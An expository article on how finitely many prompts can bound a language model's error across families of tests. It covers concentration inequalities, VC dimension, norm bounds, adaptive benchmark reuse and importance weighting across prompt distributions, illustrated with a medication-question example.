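# Can a finite set of prompts bound a language model's error across a whole family of tests?

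## What would it mean for a few prompts to control a model's error on many tests?

Evaluators test a large language model by giving it a finite set of prompts, scoring its responses and reporting the average score. People usually draw broader conclusions from that average, for instance that the model gives sound medical advice, or that it does so in Spanish as well as in English. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) treats such a conclusion as a claim about a whole family of tasks, and evaluation as the problem of inferring that claim from finitely many observed responses. Whether the claim can be proved from those responses depends on which tests it covers and what one is willing to assume about the model.

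### Prompts, errors and tests

Suppose a model answers questions about medicines. People ask it about 50 drugs, in 4 languages and 5 styles of phrasing, so every prompt falls into one of 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 cells. The *prompt distribution*, μ, gives the probability of each prompt. Someone has to choose μ, and the choice affects the model's average error, since a hospital's logs and a public chatbot's logs would yield different distributions.

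A grader gives each answer a score between 0 (wrong) and 1 (correct), and the desired score is 1. The *error function*, e(x), is the gap between the desired score and the model's expected score on prompt x. The expected score is an average, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. If its advice on x is correct nine times in ten and wrong otherwise, e(x) is 0.1. The score of a single answer equals 1 − e(x) only on average.

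The error function also includes the mistakes of the grader, which is often another language model. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, compared a model's grades with those of medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages. The model's grade was within one point of the experts' on a five-point scale for 95.6% of the Thai answers, 88.9% of the Chinese and 64.4% of the Japanese. With such a grader, e(x) for a Japanese prompt partly reflects grading mistakes, and adding more prompts would not correct them. Every guarantee below applies to the error as the grader scores it.

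A *test* is a rule that turns the error function into one number. The simplest is the average of e(x) over all prompts under μ. Another gives each prompt a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, perhaps based on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and averages w(x)e(x). A third takes the average error over a *slice*, a subset of prompts such as "questions in Spanish about anticoagulants". The *mass* of a slice is its probability under μ. A *family of tests* is the set of tests that a claim has to cover, whether or not anyone runs them.

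Slices of a test matter because overall averages hide differences between them. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* reports the accuracy of 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Mean accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese, and it also varied by vaccine. Because 71% of the questions were in English, a pooled average would be close to the English figure. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Wallace (2026) tested the effect of phrasing by giving models pairs of patient questions that differed only in wording, with the same expert-selected documents attached. The wording alone could systematically shift the answers.

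### From one test to a thousand

For a single test the theory is old and asks very little. Let evaluators draw n prompts independently from μ and record one outcome between 0 and 1 for each. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the observed average misses the true average by more than ε:

P(|observed − true| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives

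n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 the answer is about 738 prompts. So 738 random medication questions pin down the model's average error to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The formula contains neither the number of possible prompts nor anything about the model. Wu and colleagues stress this feature of ordinary testing: its validity rests on independent random sampling alone. (The sampling does have to be independent of the model's training. A model that has memorised the test prompts will score well on them and prove nothing.)

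Halving ε quadruples the required n. In the vaccine benchmark, about 300 of the questions were in Chinese. Even if they were a random draw, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about ±8 percentage points on one model's accuracy in Chinese, which is wider than the six-point gap between the English and Chinese averages. Sharper inequalities for averages with small variance would narrow the margin somewhat.

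Now suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own weighting w of how much a wrong answer matters, and each wants its own weighted average of the error. Evaluators can compute all 1,000 averages from the same scored prompts. The trouble is that each average has its own chance of being misleading, and with 1,000 of them a few probably will be. The *union bound* handles this by adding up the chances. The probability that at least one of M averages misses by more than ε is at most M times the bound for one, so it suffices to take

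n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

With M = 1,000 and the same ε and δ as before, n is about 2,120. The result is a *uniform bound*, which holds for every member of the family at once with a stated probability. A hospital can therefore look at all the results and then quote the worst of them, so long as the list of 1,000 weightings was complete before anyone drew the prompts. The number of prompts also grows slowly with the number of tests. A thousandfold increase in tests adds about 1,382 prompts, and a million tests would need roughly 3,500 in total.

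The figure of 2,120 prompts applies to tests that average over all prompts. The mean error on one of the 1,000 cells of drug, language and phrasing uses only the prompts that land in that cell. If the cells have equal mass, 2,120 random prompts leave about two in each. To learn every cell's mean error to within 0.05 by this route, evaluators need 2,120 prompts *per cell*, or about 2.1 million in all. Because of the logarithm in the formula, running many more tests on the same data requires only slightly more prompts, but each cell still needs enough prompts of its own.

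### Infinitely many tests

Many natural families of tests are infinite. We may want a claim to hold for every weighting, or for every group of patients above a certain size, including groups nobody has thought to name. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, illustrate the second case with warfarin, a common blood thinner. They took the best available model for predicting a patient's dose and broke its error down by age, race, and both together. The joint breakdown showed large differences between groups, which is a reason to distrust lists of groups defined by one attribute at a time.

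The union bound gives no guarantee for an infinite family, because ln(2M/δ) grows without limit as M does. A different proof can give a useful bound for some infinite families, but not for the family of *all* slices. Suppose the model's average error is 0.1, and there are so many possible prompts that the ones evaluators draw carry almost none of the total probability. The slice containing every prompt they did not draw then accounts for essentially all of the model's error, 0.1. The sample contains no prompt from that slice, so its estimate of the slice's contribution is zero. The estimate is off by 0.1 whether the evaluators draw 738 prompts or a million. Nobody would choose that slice on purpose, but a uniform bound has to cover it because it belongs to the family.

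### Norms as bounds on families of tests

There is another way to cover infinitely many tests, which is to bound the size of the error function as a whole. Mathematicians measure the size of a function with a *norm*. Two of them matter here, and Dai, Kosov and Temlyakov (2026), in *A Survey of Sampling Discretization of Integral and Uniform Norms*, define both for functions on any space that carries a probability distribution:

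- the *root-mean-square norm*, ‖e‖₂, is the square root of the average of e(x)² under μ;
- the *maximum norm*, ‖e‖∞, is the largest value of |e(x)| on any prompt.

If a model fails completely on one prompt in 400 and is perfect on the rest, its error has a root-mean-square norm of √(1/400) = 0.05 and a maximum norm of 1.

A bound on either norm is already a bound on a family of tests. Take any slice A with mass α. Its mean error is the average under μ of e(x) times an indicator that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, divided by α. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product of two functions is at most the product of their root-mean-square norms. The indicator has norm √α, and therefore

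mean error on A ≤ (1/α) · ‖e‖₂ · √α = ‖e‖₂ / √α.

If the root-mean-square error is 0.05, the mean error is at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 on a slice of mass 25% and at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 on a slice of mass 1%. The inequality holds for every slice of the given mass, however and whenever the slice is defined. It also covers the slice of undrawn prompts, which has mass close to 1 and therefore a mean error of at most about 0.05.

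We can judge how pessimistic the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is by comparing it with the worst case over all subpopulations with mass at least α, the family that Li and colleagues study. The worst mean error over that family is exactly the average error over the worst fraction α of the distribution. (In finance, the same quantity is the conditional value-at-risk of a portfolio.) Calculating it requires the whole upper tail of the error, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz bound requires one number. The four error functions below all have a root-mean-square norm of 0.05, and the entries give the mean error on the worst slice of each size.

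| Error function | Slice of mass 25% | Slice of mass 1% | Slice of mass 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on every prompt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 on a quarter of prompts, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 on 1% of prompts, 0 elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 on 0.25% of prompts, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz bound | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

For each size of slice, some error function reaches the bound, so improving the bound requires knowing more about the error than its norm. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 for slices with a mass below 0.25%, so it gives no information about scores between 0 and 1. For the warfarin data, Li and colleagues suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group aged 50 or over, as a sensible slice size. At that size, the same root-mean-square error guarantees a mean error of at most 0.22.

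A bound on the maximum norm applies to slices of any size. If e(x) is at most 0.05 on every prompt, then the mean error is at most 0.05 on every slice, even one containing a single question from a single patient.

The remaining difficulty is estimating the norm. The mean square of the error is an average, so random sampling can estimate it with no assumption about the model. (Evaluators can ask each prompt twice and multiply the two observed errors; if the answers are independent, the product equals e(x)² on average.) But Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean square only to within an additive ε, and ε must be very small to establish a small norm, because the norm is squared. Suppose the model makes no mistake on 738 prompts. Then the mean square is at most 0.05, so the norm is at most √0.05, or about 0.22. That limits the mean error on a slice of mass 25% to 0.45 but gives no limit for a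 slice of mass 1%. Reaching a norm of 0.05 by the same calculation requires estimating the mean square to within 0.0025, which takes about 295,000 prompts. With inequalities that use a small variance, far fewer prompts are enough when failures are rare, though the number still grows as the target norm shrinks.

Random sampling alone puts no limit on a model's error in the maximum norm, which measures the worst error. Wu and colleagues observe that for any finite record of a model's behaviour, another possible model behaves identically on the recorded prompts and differently elsewhere. The record can't limit the worst error unless there is some reason to exclude that other model.

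### Structure in the tests, or structure in the error

A proof that finitely many prompts control a model's error on infinitely many tests therefore needs an assumption beyond random sampling. It can go in either of two places.

One option is to restrict the family of tests and allow any model. For example, the tests might be limited to slices that consist of all prompts longer than some number of words. There are infinitely many such slices, but they are so similar that a few thousand random prompts can estimate every slice's contribution to the average error at once. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) study a closely related quantity, the largest gap that any test in a class can find between a model's output and the true distribution of data. For tests with yes-or-no outcomes, they show that finite samples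 can estimate this gap to any accuracy if the class has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the tests can pick out. This kind of guarantee holds even for models nobody understands, but it covers averages only to within a fixed margin, so it can miss a failure confined to very few prompts.

We can instead make an assumption about the error function. In the medication example, suppose the error on a prompt were the sum of a number for its drug, a number for its language and a number for its phrasing. The errors in all 1,000 cells would then depend on only 57 unknowns. An evaluator who could measure e(x) exactly would need one prompt for each of the 50 drugs in plain English, three more for one drug in the other languages, and four more for that drug in the other phrasings. Those 57 prompts would determine the error in every cell, and therefore the result of any test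 of those cells, including the error on the worst prompt. Real scores are noisy, so an evaluator would need more prompts in practice.

Error functions of this form make up an *N-dimensional subspace*, the set of all weighted sums of N fixed functions on prompts (here N = 57). Dai and colleagues survey theorems on *sampling discretisation*, which show when the mean square of a function over finitely many points stays within a fixed percentage of its mean square over the whole space, for every function in such a subspace at once. A percentage is much better than an additive margin when the mean square is small. Similar theorems cover the maximum norm (the largest absolute value), but they usually require more points. The survey covers functions in general, not language models, so applying its theorems to language models' errors is an inference from the mathematics and does not appear to be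 a published result. A looser assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar prompts produce similar errors, so the error on each tested prompt also limits the error on prompts like it.

An assumption about the error is harder to defend than one about the tests. Whoever makes the claim can choose the family of tests, but the model determines the error function, and the assumption has to hold even on prompts that nobody ran. The additive form in the example would fail if a certain phrasing increased the error only in a certain language, or only for one drug. Wallace tested for a roughly similar effect, between positive or negative framing and technical or plain language, and found no significant interaction. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only two features of the wording and concerns shifts in the models' answers, which may not match shifts in their error.

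## How many prompts are enough when the tests form a simple class?

An infinite family of tests can still be simple, as with the earlier slices "all prompts longer than k words", one for every k. Suppose evaluators give each prompt a score equal to its length in words if the model's answer is wrong, and zero if it is right. A slice's contribution to the average error is then the probability that this score exceeds k. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart proved in 1990, covers these probabilities for all k at once. With n random prompts, the chance that any of the observed fractions differs from its true probability by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), which is also Hoeffding's bound for a single test. So 738 random prompts are enough to estimate the contribution of every such slice to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, whatever the model.

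Most infinite families of tests require more prompts than a single test does. How many more depends on how many different patterns the tests can produce on the sampled prompts.

### Counting patterns: the VC dimension

A family of slices *shatters* a set of prompts if, for every subset of that set, some slice contains the prompts in the subset and none of the others. The *VC dimension* of the family, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

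A slice of the form "longer than k words" can contain both a 10-word prompt and a 30-word prompt (k = 5), only the longer one (k = 20) or neither (k = 40), but never only the shorter one. This family therefore shatters single prompts but no pairs, so its VC dimension is 1. Slices of the form "between j and k words" shatter this pair. But no slice of this form contains the shortest and longest of three prompts with different lengths while leaving out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The family of *all* slices shatters every finite set of prompts, so its VC dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many possible prompts.

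On 738 prompts of different lengths, the first family picks out 739 different subsets, the second picks out 272,692, and the family of all slices picks out 2⁷³⁸. By Sauer's lemma, a family of VC dimension d picks out at most about (2.72n/d)^d subsets of n prompts. This limit grows as a power of n, while Hoeffding's bound shrinks exponentially in n, so a union bound over the subsets works once n is large enough.

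One obstacle is that the patterns depend on which prompts the evaluators drew. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second sample of the same size. If the observed average for some slice is far from the true average, it is probably also far from the average in the second sample. They then pooled the two samples and split the prompts at random into two halves. The pooled prompts have only finitely many patterns, so the union bound applies.

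The number of prompts that suffices does not depend on the pattern of the model's failures. Under right-or-wrong marking, a slice's contribution to the error is the probability mass of the failures inside it. If we replace each slice with only those failures, any set the new family shatters must consist entirely of failures, so the original slices already shatter it. The new family is therefore no more complex than the original in this sense, and the same number of prompts is still enough.

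A family of tests can be large and still have a finite VC dimension. Suppose a hospital scores each prompt by a weighted sum of 20 features, such as the patient's age and the number of drugs mentioned, and looks at the prompts with positive scores. Each choice of weights defines a different slice. A theorem of Dudley's shows that the VC dimension of the whole family is at most 20.

### Comparing a model's outputs with a reference

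Aiyer and colleagues apply this theory to model-generated text. Their tests act on outputs, not on prompts. One test might return 1 if an answer includes advice to see a doctor and 0 otherwise. If 60% of pharmacists' answers contain that advice and 45% of the model's do, the gap on this test is 0.15. Aiyer and colleagues estimate the largest gap over a class of tests using samples from the reference distribution (here, the pharmacists' answers), and they treat the model's distribution as known.

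For yes-or-no tests with finite VC dimension d, they show that the number of samples needed to estimate the largest gap to within ε, with failure probability δ, is of order

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

With d = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of about 25,000 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the sample size grows than for planning an evaluation. Doubling d roughly doubles the sample size.

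A small gap means that the model's answers resemble the reference answers on the chosen tests, but they may still be wrong. If the tests depend only on the answer, a model that gave each patient another patient's answer could have a gap of zero. Tests that depend on both the prompt and the answer would avoid this problem.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of samples is enough to estimate the largest gap for every possible reference. Aiyer and colleagues show that evaluators can still roughly rank two models. Their procedure selects a model whose gap is, with high probability, at most three times the other's, plus ε. Suppose two models have gaps of 0.05 and 0.25, and ε is 0.02. With high probability, the procedure will select the first, because 0.25 is more than 3 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. If the second model's gap were 0.12, the procedure could select either. It doesn't estimate either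 gap, so the model it selects might still have a large one.

It may seem odd that any ranking is possible with an unlimited class of tests. The reason is that comparing two known models takes only one test, the one on which they differ most. Call their expected results on that test a₁ and a₂, let t be the observed average in the reference sample, and select the model whose result is closer to t. Suppose that is the first, and write d₁ and d₂ for the two models' true gaps. Then

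d₁ ≤ |a₁ − a₂| + d₂ ≤ |a₁ − t| + |a₂ − t| + d₂ ≤ 2|a₂ − t| + d₂.

The first step holds because no test separates the models by more than |a₁ − a₂|. Since |a₂ − t| is at most d₂ plus the sampling error on one test, the total is at most 3d₂ plus twice that sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,950 samples keep the extra term below 0.05 with 95% confidence, however rich the class. Aiyer and colleagues trace the factor of 3 to work by Yatracos in 1985 on estimating distributions. They also prove that no smaller factor is possible when the VC dimension is infinite. (For Rényi and KL divergences, which measure the distance between distributions without using a class of bounded tests, they show that even a rough ranking is impossible.)

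### Tests that return numbers: the fat-shattering dimension

A hospital that weights errors by harm has tests with values anywhere between 0 and 1. The relevant measure for such tests is the *fat-shattering dimension*, which ignores differences smaller than a margin γ. A family γ-shatters a set of prompts if we can give each prompt a threshold such that, for every way of marking the prompts "high" or "low", some test in the family has a value at least γ above the threshold on each prompt marked high and at least γ below its threshold on each prompt marked low. The dimension at margin γ is the size of the largest set that the family γ-shatters.

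For example, let prompts be 1 to 101 words long, and consider all weightings between 0 and 1 that depend only on length and change by at most 0.01 per word. With γ = 0.25, the weights of two prompts marked differently must be able to differ by 0.5, so their lengths must be at least 50 words apart. The largest set with this spacing has prompts of 1, 51 and 101 words, so the dimension is 3. With γ = 0.05, the required spacing falls to 10 words and the dimension rises to 11.

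Aiyer and colleagues show that finite samples can estimate the largest gap to any accuracy if the dimension is finite at every margin. Their sample size for accuracy ε can be large because it depends on the dimension at margin ε/24. In the example, ε = 0.05 gives a margin so small that prompts whose lengths differ by one word count separately, so the dimension is 101, the number of possible lengths. They also prove that no list of growth rates, even an infinite one, covers the sample sizes for all such families.

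Their first paper left open whether the factor of 3 was also the best possible for tests with values between 0 and 1. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, settled the question by showing that for every bounded class of tests, either finite samples can estimate the largest gap or a factor of 3 is the best possible for ranking. They add that this distinction matters mainly when there are infinitely many possible data points. With only N possible points, order N/ε² samples are enough to estimate the gap for any bounded class.

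### Weighted averages, with the constants

A constant times N/ε² prompts is also enough for a family of tests that suits many evaluations, and here a short calculation gives the missing constant. The family consists of all tests of the form "average of w(x)e(x) under μ", where the weighting w belongs to a fixed N-dimensional subspace. The only assumption about the errors is that |e(x)| and every observed error are at most 1. We also require the root-mean-square norm of w to be at most 1, because doubling a weighting doubles any mistake in its average.

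In the medication example, the weighting might depend on the language and the phrasing but not on the drug. There are 4 × 5 = 20 combinations of language and phrasing, so N = 20. The family contains every weighting of those combinations, including those that subtract one language's error from another's.

The subspace has a basis u₁, …, u_N in which each function's square averages 1 under μ and the product of any two different functions averages 0. In the example, if the 20 combinations have equal mass, each uᵢ can be √20 on the i-th combination and 0 elsewhere. Every weighting is a sum w = a₁u₁ + … + a_Nu_N, and its mean square is a₁² + … + a_N², which is at most 1.

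Now draw m prompts x₁, …, x_m independently from μ, and let y_j be the observed error on x_j. Its expected value is e(x_j), so noisy answers cause no difficulty. For each i, let Z_i be the amount by which the observed average of u_i(x_j)y_j misses the true average of u_i(x)e(x). Because averages add up, the miss for the weighting w is

a₁Z₁ + … + a_NZ_N.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(Z₁² + … + Z_N²) in size, and one weighting in the family reaches that value. The squared worst miss over the infinite family is therefore Z₁² + … + Z_N², a sum of only N terms.

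Each Z_i is the error in an average of m independent terms, so its expected square is the variance of one term divided by m. The variance of u_i(x)y is at most the average of u_i(x)²y², and this is at most 1 because y² ≤ 1 and u_i² averages 1. Adding the N terms gives

expected squared worst miss ≤ N/m.

With N = 20, the root-mean-square worst miss is at most √(20/2,000) = 0.1 for 2,000 prompts and 0.05 for 8,000. For a single weighting, the same calculation bounds the mean-square miss by 1/m, where m is the number of prompts, so covering the infinite family takes N times as many prompts for the same bound.

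These figures are averages over repeated draws of the sample, but a uniform bound must hold with a stated probability. By Markov's inequality, the squared worst miss is at most N/(mδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Keeping the worst miss within 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes 160,000 prompts. If the 20 combinations have equal mass, no weighting in the family exceeds √20 on any prompt, and Bousquet's form of Talagrand's inequality, which is sharper, reduces the number to about 22,000.

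For a good model, however, N/m overestimates the mean squared worst miss. With 20 combinations of equal mass, the calculation gives N/m times the average of y². If the evaluators mark answers right or wrong and the model fails 5% of the time, 400 prompts reduce the root-mean-square worst miss to 0.05. The evaluators won't know the failure rate in advance, but they can estimate it from the same prompts.

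The dimension N is the number of degrees of freedom in the weightings, so a larger family requires more prompts. If the weightings have the additive form that the previous section assumed for the error, N is 57, and a root-mean-square worst miss of 0.05 takes 22,800 prompts. If the weight can vary freely over all 1,000 cells, the same accuracy takes 400,000. The smaller family leaves out slices such as "questions in Spanish about anticoagulants", because a sum of separate numbers for drug and language cannot isolate one combination of the two.

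The calculation covers slices whose indicator lies in the subspace, which in the 20-dimensional example means any union of the 20 combinations. As before, the indicator of a slice of mass p has norm √p, so dividing it by √p gives a weighting with norm 1. The mean error on the slice is the average for that weighting, divided by √p. If every weighted average in the family is accurate to within 0.05, the mean error on a slice is accurate to within

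0.05/√p.

For a slice of mass 25% this is 0.1. For a single combination, with mass 5%, it is about 0.22.

The factor of 1/√p reflects a real loss of precision, since fewer prompts land in a small slice. But the bound also covers the case where the family's worst miss falls entirely on that slice. Of 8,000 prompts, about 400 land in each of the 20 combinations, and the mean of 400 errors typically misses by at most 0.05, compared with the bound's 0.22. An evaluator who cares only about those 20 means should therefore use the union bound from the previous section. The bound for the whole subspace is for evaluators who don't yet know which weighting they will want.

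### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Because a uniform bound covers every weighting in the infinite family, a hospital can search the whole family for the weighting that makes the model look worst and report the result with the usual margin, just as it could with the list of 1,000 weightings. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the general principle that if a sample is large enough for all functions in a class of bounded complexity, it does not matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively.

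The freedom applies only to tests in a family fixed in advance. If an analyst notices that the failures all mention grapefruit juice and then adds a slice for grapefruit juice, that slice is outside the family.

The guarantee does not cover a model that is changed in response to the prompts, because the derivation fixes the error function before drawing them. That order gives each term the right expected value and makes the misses shrink as m grows. If developers see the 8,000 prompts and patch the model until it answers all of them correctly, without improving it anywhere else, every weighted average is then zero on the sample, but the true averages are unchanged. Something similar can happen by accident when test questions get into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers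 that were not in their input. Giving those leaked items no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

Keeping the prompts secret does not fully solve the problem, because the scores also reveal information about the sample. Suppose a hidden benchmark of 8,000 yes-or-no questions reports exact scores, and someone submits 800 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%, slightly above or below by chance. The submitter then flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 60% on the benchmark, although the same random procedure would get 50% on new questions. The first 800 scores were accurate, but the last is misleading because the submitter used the earlier scores to construct the answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes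 for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that k adaptively chosen submissions to a benchmark of n questions with two possible answers can produce a bias of order √(k/n). They also prove a smaller upper limit on the bias for questions with many possible answers.

### The price of answering adaptive questions

*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of how many samples are enough when each question can depend on the answers to earlier ones. A question is any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the error function of a newly modified model. The usual method is to add a little random noise to each reported average, so that the answers reveal a lot about the distribution but almost nothing about any particular prompt. Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the average on the training data with the average on the hidden data. If the two agree,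 it reports only that they agree.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the latest bounds in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* and say they have verified them in Lean, a proof-checking system. The table compares their method with older ones for k questions and accuracy α. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so only the growth with k and α is meaningful.

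| Questions and method | Prompts needed, in order of magnitude | k = 10,000, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, ordinary averages | 1/α² | 400 |
| Adaptive, new prompts for every question | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Adaptive, same prompts, noisy answers (2015–16) | √k/α² | 40,000 |
| Adaptive, same prompts, method of Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |

The last row nearly matches known lower bounds, so for unrestricted questions it can be improved by little more than logarithmic factors. If evaluators instead reuse the same prompts and report exact averages, the √(k/n) bias means they need on the order of k/α² prompts in the worst case, as many as if they had drawn new ones each time.

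Real development is usually less adaptive than the worst case. A team might train 1,000 variants in three batches and look at the scores only between batches. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) uses the number of such rounds to bound the error in advance. Structure in the questions also helps. The result in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) depends on the questions' γ₂ norm, a measure of how much they have in common, rather than on their number. For yes-or-no questions from an N-dimensional subspace, this norm is at most √N, however many questions there are.

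### Does reuse spoil benchmarks in practice?

Older evidence suggests that reusing a test set causes little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared two rankings from over one hundred Kaggle competitions, a public one that participants could consult repeatedly and a final one based on data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) summarises similar findings for two image benchmarks. Accuracy on newly collected test sets fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but a shift in the data accounts for most of the fall. Models trained on the same benchmark also tend to make similar predictions, which reduces the opportunity to exploit chance features of the test set.

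Blum and Hardt (2015) offered another explanation, that developers mostly respond to clear improvements over the best previous score. A leaderboard that reports only such improvements needs about as many test items as it would if submissions didn't depend on earlier scores. But *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several criteria and users can weight them as they like, because a model can then be the best in many ways. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the required number of test items grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the required number of items grows like √k. With 10,000 submissions, ln k is about 9, so a medical benchmark with separate scores for 20 combinations of language and phrasing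 could plausibly be in the second regime, though the constant is unknown.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked snapshots of four benchmarks for language models, using routers that sent each question at random to one of two models. They combined the routers that looked good by majority vote into a final router. They counted a "false winner" when it ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions they had held back. When the feedback reported only new records in the overall score, false winners appeared in 48.5% of trials on average. When it instead gave a router's task-by-task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task, the figure was 95.2%. On HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten scenarios, the two figures were 0.8% and 99.2%. The final router never ranked first on the held-back questions.

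The attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions designed to exploit the leaderboard, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. The competitions and image benchmarks don't answer that question either, since they mostly ranked entries by a single score. Evaluators can get a guarantee without answering it by drawing a new sample after the developers have finished changing the model. The error function is then again fixed before the prompts are drawn, so the N/m calculation applies unchanged.

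## What changes when each test draws its own kind of prompt?

So far every test has been an average over the same prompt distribution, μ, with different weights. But a heart clinic's staff ask mostly about anticoagulants and a children's hospital's staff mostly about antibiotics, so each has its own distribution of prompts. An *environment* is a prompt distribution that defines a test in this way. The result of the test is the model's average error over prompts from that distribution. Wu and colleagues ask how many queries it takes to estimate the average error in m environments at once, each to within ε, with failure probability δ. (A query puts one prompt to the model once.)

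### Environments with nothing in common

The obvious method is to test each environment separately. With m = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give 530 queries per environment, or 530,000 in all.

In the worst case, no method does much better. Wu and colleagues prove this with environments that consist of a single prompt each. An independent coin toss sets the model's error rate on each prompt to either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. Telling the two rates apart takes order 1/ε² queries per prompt, and answers to one prompt give no information about the others, so the total is of order m/ε². Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Estimating only the error in the worst environment doesn't help either, because any of the m environments might be the worst.

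### One sample for many environments

Real environments usually overlap. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different 25 of the 50 drugs on the list, and each asks about its own 25 equally often. Two hospitals that share a dozen drugs can learn from the same questions about those drugs. Wu and colleagues therefore draw a single sample from a *proposal distribution*, q, and reuse it for every environment.

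The sample has the wrong mix of prompts for each hospital, and *importance weighting* corrects the mix. If hospital i gives prompt x the probability pᵢ(x), the weight of x for that hospital is pᵢ(x)/q(x). When q covers all 50 drugs equally, each drug gets 2% of the sample but 4% of the questions at a hospital that uses it. The weight is therefore 2 for the hospital's own drugs and 0 for the others. The weighted average has the right expected value, because

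average under q of (pᵢ(x)/q(x)) · e(x) = average under pᵢ of e(x).

Large weights make the weighted average noisy. The standard measure of their size is the χ² divergence, χ²(pᵢ‖q), which is the average under q of (pᵢ(x)/q(x) − 1)². The mean square of the weights is 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q). In the hospital example, half the weights are 2 and half are 0, so their mean square is 2 and the divergence is 1. Suppose evaluators choose q to make the largest divergence of any environment from q as small as possible. That minimized value is the *χ²-radius* of the family of environments, V. It is 0 if all the environments are identical and at most 1 for the hospitals.

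The protocol has four steps:

1. Choose a proposal q whose largest divergence is V, or close to it.
2. Draw n prompts independently from q, put each to the model and record the observed error, between 0 and 1.
3. For each environment, multiply every observed error by that environment's weight for the prompt.
4. Split the n weighted errors into blocks of equal size, average each block, and report the median of the block averages.

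The proof follows the same order. Since observed errors are at most 1, the variance of a weighted error is at most 1 + V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of 8(1 + V)/ε² queries misses the true value by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median can miss by more than ε only if at least half the blocks do, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. A union bound over the m environments then shows that the number of queries needed is at most of order

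(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε².

With V = 1 and ε = 0.1, each block has 1,600 queries. Wu and colleagues give the number of blocks only as an unspecified constant times a logarithm, but a Chernoff bound gives the constant. The chance that at least half of B blocks miss is at most exp(−0.413B). Bringing this below δ/m = 0.00005 requires 24 blocks, or 38,400 queries for all 1,000 hospitals. That is about a fourteenth of the 530,000 queries needed for separate tests.

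Even 38,400 is generous for this example. No weight exceeds 2, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the ordinary weighted average, and 2,120 queries are enough. The median is useful when a few weights are much larger. Suppose 1% of a hospital's questions concern a drug that makes up only 0.01% of the sample, and the rest of its questions match the sample. The weight for that drug is 100, and Hoeffding's inequality would require 5.3 million queries. The mean square of the weights is still only about 2, so the median-of-means protocol needs the same 38,400 as before. (Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, would need about 11,300 here, but that number also grows with the largest weight.)

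Sharing a sample takes more queries than testing each environment separately when the environments have too little in common. With the same m, ε and δ, the protocol needs 19,200(1 + V) queries, so separate tests need fewer once V exceeds about 27. If no two environments have a prompt in common, V is m − 1 = 999. At least one environment then receives at most a thousandth of any shared sample, and the protocol needs 19.2 million queries.

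### How much of the cost is unavoidable

No analysis of the same sample can remove the dependence on overlap, at least under a condition on the weights. Let S be the largest mean-square weight of any environment under the chosen q, which is at least 1 + V. Wu and colleagues construct two models, one with error rates slightly above 1/2 and the other slightly below. On each prompt, the error rates differ from 1/2 in proportion to the prompt's weight in the environment that attains S. The models' average errors in that environment differ by 2ε, but a single answer is such weak evidence of which model produced it that telling them apart takes on the order of S/ε² queries.

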